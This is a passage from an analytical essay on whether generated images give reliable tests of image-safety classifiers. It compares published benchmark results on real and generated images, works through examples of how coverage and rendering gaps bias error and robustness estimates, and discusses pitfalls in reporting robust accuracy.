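Anyone who runs an open model can easily avoid this limit by switching off the separate filter, but users of a commercial service usually can't. Both figures above come from Stable Diffusion, so current services may delete far more or far fewer harmless images.

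### Text, counts and missing objects

Generators have improved most clearly at rendering text. Early diffusion models couldn't produce legible text, so their images lacked posters, captions and memes whose words decide whether the picture is safe. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) prompted five generators to put offensive words into images. They then extracted the text with character-recognition software and ran it through a text classifier that had flagged all the original words. The classifier flagged the text from 49.66% of the images by SDXL, a 2023 model, and from 90.83% of those by FLUX. Some of the words it didn't flag were misspelled but easy for a person to recognise, so the share of images with readable text is probably higher.

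More legible text in generated images also lets testers check whether classifiers miss offensive words. With images from an older generator such as SDXL, a tester couldn't easily have told whether a classifier had missed an offensive word or whether there was no legible word to find. Of the FLUX images, the MultiHeaded classifier flagged only 16.24% and Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 46.45%. Neither was built to read text, and an operator that permits swearing might not want all of these images flagged.

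A current generator could probably draw something like the Brazilian breast cancer post, with a readable title above eight small pictures, but somebody would have to ask for it. Better rendering therefore helps only with the difficult cases that test designers already know about.

Image generators have also become better at getting counts and spatial relations right. Adamkiewicz and colleagues report that newer models score higher on GenEval, which checks whether an image shows the requested colours, positions and numbers of objects. Showing these correctly is still much simpler than making clear whether two people are fighting or wrestling.

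Image generators still have difficulty leaving out things the prompt says should be absent. All four generators that Teotia and colleagues tested, including FLUX.1-dev, tended to draw pillows and blankets on beds when the prompt said "without pillows" or "without blanket". Most also had trouble showing objects as "open" or "closed" when asked, even though both states appeared when the prompt didn't mention them. A test designer who asks for a fight with no referee may therefore get a referee, and should check the images or describe only what is present.

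### A test that scored 97% and a class that scored 14%

How a set is built can matter a great deal even when the comparison includes no real photographs. In *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell whether a generated image and the text with it were meant as satire, art or misinformation. The task isn't NSFW detection, but like many safety decisions, it depends on purpose.

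They built their training data from Twitter and Reddit posts with real images. SDXL redrew 87,522 of these images, and each post kept its original text. The researchers set aside a fifth of the posts for validation. They then tested the classifiers on 9,576 posts with AI-generated images that users had made and shared themselves. Their best classifier, which combines CLIP features of the image and the text, had the following accuracy:

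| Test data | Satire | Art | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 94.61% | 99.53% | 95.75% |
| Users' posts on Twitter | 13.56% | 72.71% | 85.59% |
| Users' posts on Reddit | 69.59% | 61.36% | – |

Average accuracy was 96.6% on the validation set but 71.6% on users' posts, a drop the researchers would have missed if they had tested only on the validation set. On satire from Twitter, the classifier did much worse than the 33% expected from guessing, so it must have been making a systematic mistake.

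Skoularikis and colleagues point to an imbalance in the posts they used to build the training data. All 29,174 misinformation posts came from Twitter, but only 3,789 of the satirical posts did, while 25,385 came from Reddit. Almost nine in ten of the Twitter posts were therefore misinformation. A classifier could do well on this data by learning to recognize Twitter posts and labeling them misinformation, which would also explain its good result on real misinformation.

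The imbalance probably isn't the whole explanation, because a random split would give the validation set the same imbalance. About 13% of the satire in that set would come from Twitter, and the classifier got 5.4% of all the satire wrong. Even if all those errors were on Twitter posts, it classified about 58% of the Twitter satire correctly. The drop from 58% to 13.6% must come from other differences. For example, the users' images came from many generators rather than one, and users chose which images to post. The text may also differ, since a classifier that read only the text got just 65.4% of the users' posts right.

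Synthetic origin alone can't explain the gap, because nearly all the images in both sets were generated. A detector flagged 82% of the users' images as generated, so a few may be real. Testing on generated images collected from users would have avoided much of the error, while testing on a similarly unbalanced set of photographs might not have.

### Photograph collections have gaps too

A large generated set can cover more than a small collection of photographs. The Describable Textures Dataset, a standard collection, has 5,640 Flickr images in 47 categories. The generated texture dataset has 246,285 images in 56 categories, and its makers report that it is more diverse. Prompts based on thousands of real captions may also include situations that a few hundred photographs don't. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured a rise in coverage with captions, which supports this.

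Prompts from user logs are another good source. DiffusionDB, a public collection, contains two million images with the prompts that users wrote for them. Stöckl points out that it is skewed towards the interests of people trying out Stable Diffusion. This skew is mostly an advantage when testing a classifier that screens a generator's output, since users' requests determine the images it will see, but it biases tests of a classifier that screens photographs.

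Researchers who collect real material by keyword or source also have to make a list, and they risk leaving something out too. Skoularikis and colleagues accepted only posts in English, and they limited Reddit posts to popular ones with at least four words in the title. They found no Reddit community that consistently represented misinformation, so their test has no misinformation from Reddit.

The larger difference is therefore that a generated test set is built from a list of image types, while a random sample of uploads can include types nobody has thought of. The sample will usually contain too few images of such a type to measure how often a classifier gets it wrong, but once somebody has noticed the type, a generator can supply the additional images needed.

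## How differently do classifiers score real and generated images?

Qu and colleagues tested seven classifiers on real and generated sexual images for UnsafeBench, and the classifiers ranked quite differently on the two sets. The best classifier on the generated images came sixth on the real ones. The researchers first posted these results in May 2024, so current vision-language models may behave differently.

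### Seven classifiers on sexual images

To build the benchmark, the researchers searched two public sources for the same 158 keywords, 12 to 16 for each of their eleven categories. They collected 5,815 web images, which count as real, from LAION-5B, and 7,117 images from Lexica, a gallery where people share the images they generate with AI. Two researchers labelled each image independently, and a third labelled any they disagreed on. The researchers discarded images they couldn't call either safe or unsafe, which left 10,146.

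They ran eight classifiers on these images. Q16 isn't designed for sexual content, so they tested only the other seven on that category, which has 510 real and 544 generated images. SD_Filter is the safety checker built into Stable Diffusion, and LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V are general vision-language models. A dash in the table means the researchers list no training set of labelled safe and unsafe images for that classifier.

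| Classifier | Training images | F1, real | F1, generated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | – | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| SD_Filter | – | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| InstructBLIP | – | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| NSFW_Detector | real | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| MultiHeaded | generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | – | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |
| NudeNet | real | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |

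Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* classifiers whose ranks differ by *d*, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

The squared differences in rank, from top to bottom of the table, are 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 25 and 0. They add up to 44, so ρ = 1 − 264/336, or about 0.21. The classifiers' ranking on generated images was therefore a weak guide to their ranking on real ones.

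Most of the disagreement comes from LLaVA and MultiHeaded. Removing LLaVA raises the correlation to 0.6, and removing both raises it to 0.9. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only seven classifiers. If they were a random sample of all classifiers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

The disagreement would still have mattered to someone choosing a classifier in 2024. GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost about $20 per thousand images, so many people would have wanted a free model. Going by the generated images, they would have chosen LLaVA, even though SD_Filter scored higher on real images (0.833 versus 0.674).

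With just over 500 images per source, each change in the table has a sampling error of roughly ±4 to 7 points. The gains for LLaVA and MultiHeaded and the drops for SD_Filter and NSFW_Detector are larger than this, but the other three drops could be noise.

### The share of unsafe images also moves F1

Some of the change in F1 comes from the share of unsafe images in each test set rather than from how the images were made. A program that flags every image has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share *p* of unsafe images, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In the sexual category, 69% of the real images and 61% of the generated ones are unsafe, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.817 on the real images and 0.757 on the generated ones.

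This is a demanding baseline. Only GPT-4V and SD_Filter beat it on the real images, and InstructBLIP merely equals it on the generated ones.

The same calculation shows how large a drop in F1 the mix of images can explain. If a classifier's recall and false positive rate are the same on both sources, its F1 falls by at most six points, and it falls that far only if the classifier flags every image. With 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, it would fall by less than two points. SD_Filter and NSFW_Detector each lost more than ten points, so they probably had higher error rates on the generated images. LLaVA and MultiHeaded scored higher on the generated images, even though the mix lowers F1.

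In some other categories the mix differs far more. GPT-4V covers all eleven:

| Category | Unsafe share, real | Unsafe share, generated | GPT-4V F1, real | GPT-4V F1, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 22% | 10% | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Harassment | 24% | 20% | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| Violence | 39% | 45% | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Self-harm | 14% | 24% | 0.557 | 0.613 |
| Sexual | 69% | 61% | 0.866 | 0.827 |
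| Shocking | 27% | 72% | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Illegal activity | 56% | 50% | 0.897 | 0.701 |
| Deception | 50% | 18% | 0.827 | 0.422 |
| Political | 41% | 76% | 0.605 | 0.909 |
| Health | 21% | 53% | 0.405 | 0.621 |
| Spam | 45% | 33% | 0.718 | 0.171 |

In ten of the eleven categories, all except Violence, GPT-4V's F1 moved in the same direction as the share of unsafe images. GPT-4V's overall F1 was almost identical, at 0.712 on real images and 0.707 on generated ones, but only because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

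The mix doesn't fully explain these scores either. If GPT-4V's error rates on spam had stayed the same, its F1 on the generated images would have been at least 0.61, whatever its recall, but it was 0.17. Spam consists mostly of written offers, and Stable Diffusion could rarely render legible text at the time, so the generated "spam" may not have looked much like real spam.

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the share of unsafe images, so they are better than F1 for comparing two sources. Qu and colleagues published F1 by source but not these two rates. Their dataset records each image's source and label, so anyone with access could rerun the classifiers and calculate both.

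### LAION and Lexica differ in more than origin

Even with better measures, the researchers would be comparing two collections that differ in many ways. The Lexica images were more often paintings or grids of small pictures, and the researchers' small experiment on style and layout suggests that both make unsafe content harder to detect. By their measurements, the Lexica images were also noisier and more complex. The same keyword can also return different subjects, because LAION's captions describe existing pictures, while Lexica's prompts describe pictures that people wanted to make.

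The drop on generated images therefore combines a coverage gap with a rendering gap. Separating the two would require comparing real and generated images that have the same content and style.

The annotators also discarded 29% of the generated images, compared with 13% of the real ones. Most of the discarded generated images were impossible to judge, for example because they were blurry or contained unreadable text. The scores on Lexica therefore cover only the clearer 71%, but a company that screens its own generator's output can't discard the unclear pictures.

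Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.49 for the real images and 0.46 for the generated ones. Given how often they used each label, this means that two annotators agreed on roughly 71% of the real images and 64% of the generated ones. Some of the final labels are therefore probably wrong, and a classifier that gets such an image right is marked wrong. This probably lowers scores on both sets of images, perhaps slightly more on the generated ones.

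SD_Filter may have had a special disadvantage on Lexica. Most of the images there come from Stable Diffusion, and users who left its filter on could share only images it hadn't flagged, so the unsafe images on Lexica may include an unusually large number that the filter missed. This could account for some of SD_Filter's ten-point drop, though nobody knows how many users left the filter on.

The reliance on Stable Diffusion also limits how well the results generalize to other generators. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tested a related task, telling AI-generated art from human art. Every detector caught more than 91% of the images from the two generators used in its training, but fewer than 57% of those from a newer version of Stable Diffusion. Safety classifiers have a different job and may be less sensitive to the generator, but a score measured on the 2024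 Lexica images could easily be wrong for a 2026 generator.

### Why training on generated images helps

MultiHeaded was trained on 800 generated images, and it performed twelve points better on generated test images than on real ones. The formula for CLIP-based classifiers, *s* = σ(*w* · *f* + *b*), shows one way this can happen.

Suppose that generating an image instead of photographing it always adds the same vector *d* to its feature vector *f*. The sum inside σ then changes by *w* · *d*. If a classifier trained on photographs flags an image when this sum is above zero, the sum might average +2 for unsafe photographs and −2 for safe ones. With a *w* · *d* of −1.5, the averages for generated images would be +0.5 and −3.5. The classifier would miss many unsafe generated images, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A classifier trained on generated images would have learned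 a *b* that accounts for *d*.

Changing the threshold would fix this problem completely, but not if the weights *w* relied on features that separate safe from unsafe images in only one source. With just 800 training images, for instance, MultiHeaded could have learned that certain painting styles go with unsafe prompts, a pattern that would be useless on photographs. A tester can distinguish the two problems by measuring, within each source, how often a random unsafe image scores higher than a random safe one. If this figure is the same for both sources, a separate threshold for each would remove most of the difference.

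The closest to a controlled comparison in UnsafeBench is between MultiHeaded and NSFW_Detector, which both put a small trained classifier on top of CLIP. NSFW_Detector, which was trained on real images, scored 10.5 points lower on generated images than on real ones, while MultiHeaded scored 12.3 points higher, a difference of almost 23 points. Both were tested on the same images, so differences in difficulty between the sources should largely cancel out. But their training data also differed in size and in how "unsafe" was defined, which may account for some of the gap.

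LLaVA's gain of 19 points, the largest of all, is hard to explain by training source alone, because its developers trained it on captioned web images and written instructions, not on a collection of generated unsafe pictures. Perhaps it only recognises blatant content, and people who prompt for sexual images get more blatant ones than a web search finds. Measuring recall separately for each image source would help to test this.

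Qu and colleagues later created PerspectiveVision by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench, including both real and generated images. It scored 0.844 on the remaining 20%, but only 0.675 on the 800 generated images used to train MultiHeaded. This was still better than GPT-4V's 0.577, which the researchers attribute to the generated images in PerspectiveVision's training data. That is plausible, but confirming it would require testing a version trained only on the real images. The 0.17 drop also suggests that training on one collection of generated images helps only to a limited extent on another, though the two collections cover different categories.

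A classifier can have a similar advantage on its own developers' dataset even when the way the images were made doesn't change. In *SafeVision*'s tests on four benchmarks with several categories, the LlavaGuard model beat GPT-4o only on LlavaGuard's own dataset. SafeVision beat GPT-4o by more than 15 points on its developers' new benchmark, but by about one point on UnsafeBench. Developers choose the categories, write the definitions and often label the images, and their classifiers learn those choices. This could explain some of what looks like an effect of generated images.

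MultiHeaded may have benefited in the same way, because UnsafeBench's lead researchers had also built it. But their labelling habits would have helped it on the real images too, so this can't easily explain why it did better on the generated ones.

### What carries over to photographs

Training on generated unsafe images can also work well for photographs. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP to give an unsafe image a feature vector close to that of similar safe content. All the unsafe images in the training data were generated. The model isn't a classifier, but it has to recognise unsafe content to shift its feature vector.

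They then tested it on photographs from three collections: NudeNet, a public list of NSFW links, and SMID, a set of pictures rated for moral content. For each unsafe photograph, the model picked the closest caption from a pool of safe and unsafe ones. The table shows the share of chosen captions that were unsafe, so lower is better. Safe-CLIP is an earlier method trained on the same data.

| Photographs | Original CLIP | Retrained on safe images only | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
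|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW links | 91.6% | 91.1% | 21.1% | 18.5% |
| NudeNet | 94.1% | 93.7% | 13.0% | 10.7% |
| SMID | 96.3% | 88.3% | 14.2% | 3.1% |

The second column is a useful control. Retraining on safe images alone changed little, so the generated unsafe material must have made the difference.

The unsafe captions in the pool came from the same machine-written collection as the training captions, so the model might have learned to avoid captions of that type whatever the photograph showed. Yousaf and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by putting the retrained image encoder into LLaVA and having LLaVA describe the photographs. For the NudeNet photographs, a language model judged 75.5% of the descriptions unsafe before retraining and 25.4% after, compared with 66.8% after retraining on safe images alone. What the model learned from generated images largely carried over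 to photographs.

Tests on generated images again ranked the models correctly, but they didn't reliably show the size of the improvement. Each model had to match an unsafe generated image with its safe caption. On one generated set, SafeR-CLIP succeeded 24.6% of the time and Safe-CLIP 23.8%, a difference of about 1 percentage point. On another, NSFWCaps, the figures were 72.3% and 47.1%, a difference of about 25 points.

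NSFWCaps was built from closely matched captions and includes only images that passed a filter based on NudeNet and Q16, so it contains few of the unsafe images that those detectors miss. The tests on photographs use a different measure, so their numbers can't be compared directly with these figures. But on all five collections, SafeR-CLIP does better than Safe-CLIP, and Safe-CLIP does far better than the original.

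### Three scores for ShieldGemma-2

Google's ShieldGemma-2 has published F1 scores for sexual content of 88.6% on an internal benchmark of generated images, and 64.2% and 76.7% in tests on UnsafeBench. These scores alone are not enough to conclude that the model does well on generated images because it learned from them, and badly on everything else.

The model did learn from similar images. According to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the developers generated about 10,000 training images per policy and added 120,000 images from the web. The same internal pipeline produced the benchmark, which has about 500 images per policy. But they also ran other models on both tests, and those models had no special training on the pipeline's images:

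| Model | F1, internal generated set | F1, UnsafeBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2 | 88.6% | 64.2% | 24.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 82.5% | 50.4% | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3% | 57.1% | 23.2 |
| LlavaGuard, with Google's policy | 80.0% | 42.1% | 37.9 |

The other models lost about as much or more, so ShieldGemma-2's familiarity with the pipeline explains little of its drop. Differences between the tests are a better explanation. Google's team kept only the UnsafeBench images that fit its policies and relabelled them under its own rule for sexual content, which covers explicit acts, pornography and erotic nudity. UnsafeBench's definition also covers suggestive poses and sensual dancing. The team reports that relabelling greatly reduced the number of unsafe images, which lowers F1 even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. The 603 images it kept include both real and generated ones,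 so these results don't compare photographs with generated images.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests its classifier under five different policies, whereas UnsafeBench and most other benchmarks use only one.

Panchal and colleagues used UnsafeBench's original labels and all 1,054 sexual images, and got 76.7%. Google's relabelling probably accounts for part of the 12-point gap, along with any difference in settings.

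The higher figure is also less impressive than it looks, because flagging all 1,054 images would score 78.6%. The published precision and recall imply that ShieldGemma-2 flagged about 94% of the unsafe images and roughly nine in ten of the safe ones, so its answers were almost useless for telling them apart. Giakoumoglou and colleagues similarly found that the same model ranked generated sexual images no better than chance. Google's own tests went much better, so both teams may have run the model in a way that didn't suit it.

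F1 can be misleading here, as FalconsAI's results show. It flagged 41% of the unsafe images and about 7% of the safe ones, so its flags help distinguish the two, even though its F1 is only 56.3%, twenty points below ShieldGemma-2's.

Settings matter for other classifiers too. NudeNet scored 76.0% in Panchal and colleagues' test and 62.4% in Qu and colleagues', on the same images with the same labels. The two teams seem to have used different versions. This gap of almost 14 points is larger than any classifier's drop from real to generated sexual images. GPT-4V's overall F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on which of three instructions it received. A comparison between real and generated images is therefore informative only if the same team runs the same version with the same settings on both.

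Google, Panchal and colleagues, and SafeVision's developers all used UnsafeBench, but each reports a single score for the benchmark's real and generated images combined. It is therefore unclear whether newer classifiers still show the pattern seen in 2024.

*GuardianBench* (2026) has the kind of design that could answer this question, although its subject is whether household instructions are safe to carry out in a pictured scene. Its main images are generated, and its developers also ran the same 16 models on 50 real photographs, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction, to check whether the models' ranking stayed roughly the same. With only 100 answers per model, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. A check of this size can detect a move from first place to sixth, as happened with LLaVA, but not a swap between models with similar scores.

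### Robustness by source

Qu and colleagues also compared how easily small alterations fool the classifiers on real and generated images. For each classifier, they drew three samples of 500 images that it had labelled correctly, and altered each image in four ways. One added random noise, and the other three used the classifier's gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They left out GPT-4V because its gradients aren't public.

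The simplest of these attacks is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's error *L*:

altered image = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*).

With ε set to 0.01, the change is hard to see. The table gives each classifier's robust accuracy.

| Classifier | FGSM, real | FGSM, generated | Average of four, real | Average of four, generated |
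|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.497 | 0.313 | 0.417 | 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.707 | 0.474 | 0.507 | 0.408 |
| SD_Filter | 0.603 | 0.353 | 0.413 | 0.355 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.603 | 0.451 | 0.507 | 0.444 |
| NudeNet | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.299 | 0.290 |
| LLaVA | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.725 | 0.666 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.621 | 0.648 | 0.563 | 0.634 |

Under FGSM, every classifier except InstructBLIP did worse on the generated images, and four of them scored 15 to 25 points lower. The averages make this difference look smaller because the five conventional classifiers got almost everything right under random noise and almost everything wrong under PGD, a stronger attack that repeats the FGSM step many times. Half of their average therefore hardly depends on which images are used.

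The researchers attribute the difference mainly to confidence. The conventional classifiers tended to be less confident about generated images, even when they labelled them correctly, and a less confident answer is easier to reverse. For a classifier that uses σ, a confidence of 90% puts the sum inside σ 2.2 away from the threshold, while a confidence of 70% puts it only 0.85 away. Shifting the sum by 1.5 towards the threshold reverses the second answer but not the first.

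This is probably part of the explanation, but NSFW_Detector doesn't fit it well. Its median confidence was about the same for real and generated images, yet it lost 15 points under FGSM. Qu and colleagues also found that alterations of the same size generally increased the classifiers' error more on generated images, which would explain a drop even at equal confidence.

Training on generated images didn't make MultiHeaded robust to attacks on them either. It classified sexual generated images much better than real ones, but its robust accuracy under FGSM was 23 points lower on generated images than on real ones, nearly the largest drop in the table. A developer could add generated images to the training data and improve accuracy on them, yet still have a classifier that is easier to fool on them than on photographs. PerspectiveVision did much better, with an average robust accuracy of 0.912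 on MultiHeaded's 800 generated images. It started from a larger model and was trained on far more images, so having generated images in its training data is probably not the only reason.

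## How do the gaps bias an estimate of robustness?

A test on generated images can give the wrong error rate for a classifier because the test has the wrong mix of images (a coverage gap), or because the classifier responds differently to generated images than to photographs (a rendering gap). A simple formula separates the two effects. It also applies to robustness, because it works for error rates measured after a perturbation.

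Divide the target population into kinds of image. Let *p* be the share of each kind and *e* the classifier's error rate on photographs of that kind. The true error rate is the sum over all kinds,

*E* = Σ *p* · *e*.

In the generated set, each kind has a share *q* and an error rate *ê*, so the test estimates

*Ê* = Σ *q* · *ê*.

Adding and subtracting Σ *q* · *e* gives

*Ê* − *E* = Σ (*q* − *p*) · *e* + Σ *q* · (*ê* − *e*).

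The first sum is the coverage term and the second is the rendering term. For robustness, *e* and *ê* are the error rates after the perturbation. The formula assumes that all the labels are correct, and prompt labels add further error.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) links this decomposition to work that Oaxaca and Blinder each published in 1973 on explaining disparities between groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the usual version for machine learning, which splits a change in performance into a "covariate shift" (different inputs) and an "outcome shift" (different outcomes for the same inputs). Many methods assume that only the inputs change. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) points out that this amounts to setting the outcome shift to zero. A tester makes the same assumption by reweighting a generated set to match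 the mix of real uploads and then trusting the result.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A platform receives three kinds of unsafe photograph: plain ones, ones with the unsafe content partly hidden, and a kind that the test designer didn't foresee and so left out of the generated set.

| Kind of unsafe image | Share of photographs | Photographs missed | Share of generated set | Generated images missed |
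|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 5% | 90% | 8% |
| Partly hidden | 12% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Unforeseen | 8% | 60% | 0% | – |

The classifier misses 0.80 × 5 + 0.12 × 30 + 0.08 × 60 = 12.4% of the unsafe photographs, so its true recall is 87.6%. On the generated set it misses 0.90 × 8 + 0.10 × 30 = 10.2%, for an estimated recall of 89.8%.

The estimate is only 2.2 points too high because two larger errors happen to partly cancel. The coverage term is 0.10 × 5 − 0.02 × 30 − 0.08 × 60 = −4.9 points, because the generated set's wrong mix of images lowers the measured error rate. The rendering term is 0.90 × 3 = +2.7 points, because the classifier has extra trouble with generated images.

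Because the near-agreement is accidental, improving the test can make the estimate worse. Suppose a better generator makes plain images so realistic that the classifier misses only 5% of them, the same as for photographs. This closes the rendering gap but raises the estimated recall to 92.5%, almost five points too high. Reweighting doesn't help much either. Correcting the ratio of plain to partly hidden images in the original set only moves the estimate from 89.8% to 89.1%, because the set still has no unforeseen images to weight.

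With other numbers, the estimate is too low. If a designer who wants a demanding test makes half the generated images partly hidden and the miss rates stay at their original values, the estimated recall is 81.0%. The coverage term changes sign, to +5.1 points, because the extra hard images outweigh the missing kind. If the designer instead keeps the original mix but uses a generator whose plain images the classifier misses 15% of the time, the estimate is 83.5%. Since the bias can go either way, a tester can't treat a score on generated images as an upper or lower limit without knowing more about both gaps.

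The same formula applies to false alarms on safe images, where small biases matter more. Suppose the measured false alarm rate is 1% but the true rate is 2%. If one upload in a hundred is unsafe and recall is 87.6%, precision is 31% instead of the 47% calculated from the test.

### What the generated set can't reveal

The classifier's error rate on the unforeseen kind has no effect on the test result. If the classifier missed none of those photographs, its true recall would be 92.4%, and if it missed all of them, 84.4%, but the estimate would be 89.8% in both cases. Even a tester who knew that the unforeseen kind made up 8% of unsafe uploads, and whose generated images were rendered perfectly, could only narrow the true recall to an eight-point range.

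*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the generator doesn't cover part of the real population, a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on generated images and nearly as wrong as possible on the uncovered real ones. A tester can't detect this from the generated images alone, however many there are. A small measured distance between the generated and real images doesn't rule it out either.

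They also built such a classifier. They captioned 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears and had four recent generators recreate them from the captions. Then they trained a network on the generated images with correct labels and on the photographs with inverted labels. It misclassified 99.25% of photographs but at most 0.5% of generated images. The researchers acknowledge that nobody would train a classifier like this by accident, so the experiment shows what a test on generated images could fail to detect, but it doesn't show what usually happens.

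For ordinary training, their results are much more reassuring. They trained 90 network designs on the generated images only. Designs that made fewer errors on new generated images also tended to make fewer on photographs, and *r*² reached 0.92 for the best of the four generators. But the captions came from the photographs, so the generated images matched the photographs' mix of content unusually well. A set built from a designer's own list might do worse.

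To measure the two terms, a tester needs labelled photographs and has to decide what counts as the same kind of image. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare error rates only on inputs that are common in both datasets, and account separately for inputs that are rare or absent in one of them. To find the common inputs, they train a second classifier to tell the datasets apart and give most weight to the examples it can't clearly assign to either one. This could easily fail with generated images and photographs. Odunlami and colleagues' network distinguished their generated images from photographs almost perfectly, so hardly any images would count as common. Cai and colleagues' method also works with a description of each input instead of the input itself. For image safety, the description could record what each picture shows,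 such as how much of the unsafe content is hidden.

### Changes to pixels and changes to meaning

"Robustness" can mean two different properties. A classifier has *pixel robustness* if its label stays the same when noise, compression or an attack changes the image slightly but leaves its content alone. It has *semantic robustness* if its label depends on the image's meaning, so that the label changes when a small detail makes a safe image unsafe, and stays the same when the scene looks different but is equally safe or unsafe.

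A high score for pixel robustness is not, on its own, evidence of semantic robustness. A classifier that labels every image safe is perfectly robust to pixel changes, because no perturbation alters its answer. But when a safe image and an unsafe one differ in a single detail, it always mislabels the unsafe one.

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) built a test from such pairs. They took unsafe images from the dataset behind the LlavaGuard model and had an image editor remove the one thing that made each image unsafe, such as an insulting gesture. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand, leaving 1,510 pairs. They then gave vision-language models each image with a written policy. No model exceeded 76% accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. The most common mistake on a pair was to call both images safe.

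All eight models in the published comparison were less accurate on the pairs than on LlavaGuard's own images, by about three points on average. They did worse mainly on the unsafe images, which nobody had edited, so the editing does not explain most of the drop. GPT-4o flagged 46.2% of the unsafe images in LlavaGuard's dataset and 39.2% of those in the pairs. The published figures imply that its false positive rate rose only from about 10% to 13%, and that the rates for the other seven models barely changed or fell. The drop is probably due to selection, because the method keeps images that one small edit can make safe and so favours unsafe images with a small decisive detail. In terms of the formula, it is mostly a coverage effect.

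Despite their negative result, Odunlami and colleagues show that good performance on generated images does carry over to nearby photographs if neither the classifier's score nor the correct answer changes abruptly between similar images. In image safety, the correct answer often does change abruptly, as in pairs like these. Moving a hand a few centimetres can decide whether a nipple is covered, so a photograph has to be very close to a generated image for the guarantee to apply.

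The evidence on whether one kind of robustness predicts another is mixed, and it mostly concerns changes in appearance. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial pixel changes predicts robustness to differences between real collections weakly at best. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes a known trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with new data, but its theory also identifies cases where adversarial perturbations help with both. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found, across more than 100,000 models, that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others.

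*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested networks that label every part of a street scene, comparing their scores on artificially degraded photographs with their scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. Average scores on the two correlated at 0.759. For individual conditions, the correlation ranged from 0.867 for snow to 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost (0.680) predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. An average over many perturbations can therefore be a fair guide to general robustness even when individual tests poorly predict the conditions they are named after. But fog doesn't change what a street scene contains, so these results don't show that a classifier that copes with noise can also tell wrestling from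 assault.

### Two misleading ways to report robust accuracy

Some studies, including UnsafeBench, measure robust accuracy only on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the perturbation. This *conditional* robust accuracy isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it can make a worse classifier look better. Suppose classifier A labels 90% of the original images correctly and keeps 40% of those correct under attack, while classifier B labels 70% correctly and keeps 50%. B has the higher conditional robust accuracy, even though A is much more accurate on the original images. If images that were wrong before the attack stay wrong, A also labels slightly more of all the attacked images correctly (0.90 × 0.40 = 36%, compared with 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% for B).

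Counting only correctly labelled images also changes the mix of image kinds in the test. In the worked example, the unforeseen kind makes up 8% of the unsafe photographs but only 3.7% of those the classifier catches, so a robustness test on the caught photographs would give this kind less than half its proper weight. If the classifier missed every photograph of this kind, the kind would disappear from the test, and the classifier's worst weakness could not lower its robustness score.

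Publishing accuracy before and after the perturbation on the same full set of images solves this, because readers can then calculate either measure. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) does something similar for NSFW detection, reporting how the models sort safe and unsafe images with and without an attack.

An average over several perturbations can also mislead, especially when one of them is harmless. Suppose a classifier keeps 60%, 5% and 0% of its answers under three attacks, an average of about 22%. Adding a test with faint random noise, which never changes the classifier's answers, raises the average to 41%. These numbers are close to UnsafeBench's results for Stable Diffusion's safety filter. The classifier hasn't improved, but a reader who sees only the average might think it withstands a typical attack two times in five.

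A test that barely affects the classifiers also shrinks the measured difference between real and generated images, as it did in UnsafeBench. Agnihotri and colleagues also report each network's worst score over all the perturbations, which an easy test can't inflate. The worst score is less useful when one attack fools nearly every classifier, because all the classifiers then score close to zero. It is safest to report the results for each perturbation separately.

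### Does the bias cancel when only the drop is compared?

A defender of generated test sets might argue that biased error rates don't matter for robustness, because the tester reports only the drop in accuracy when the same generated images are perturbed. If the set makes accuracy too high or too low by the same amount before and after the perturbation, the bias cancels in the subtraction.

This is true if the amounts really are the same. Let *d* be the drop in accuracy on photographs of each kind and *d̂* the drop on generated images of that kind. The bias in the estimated drop is

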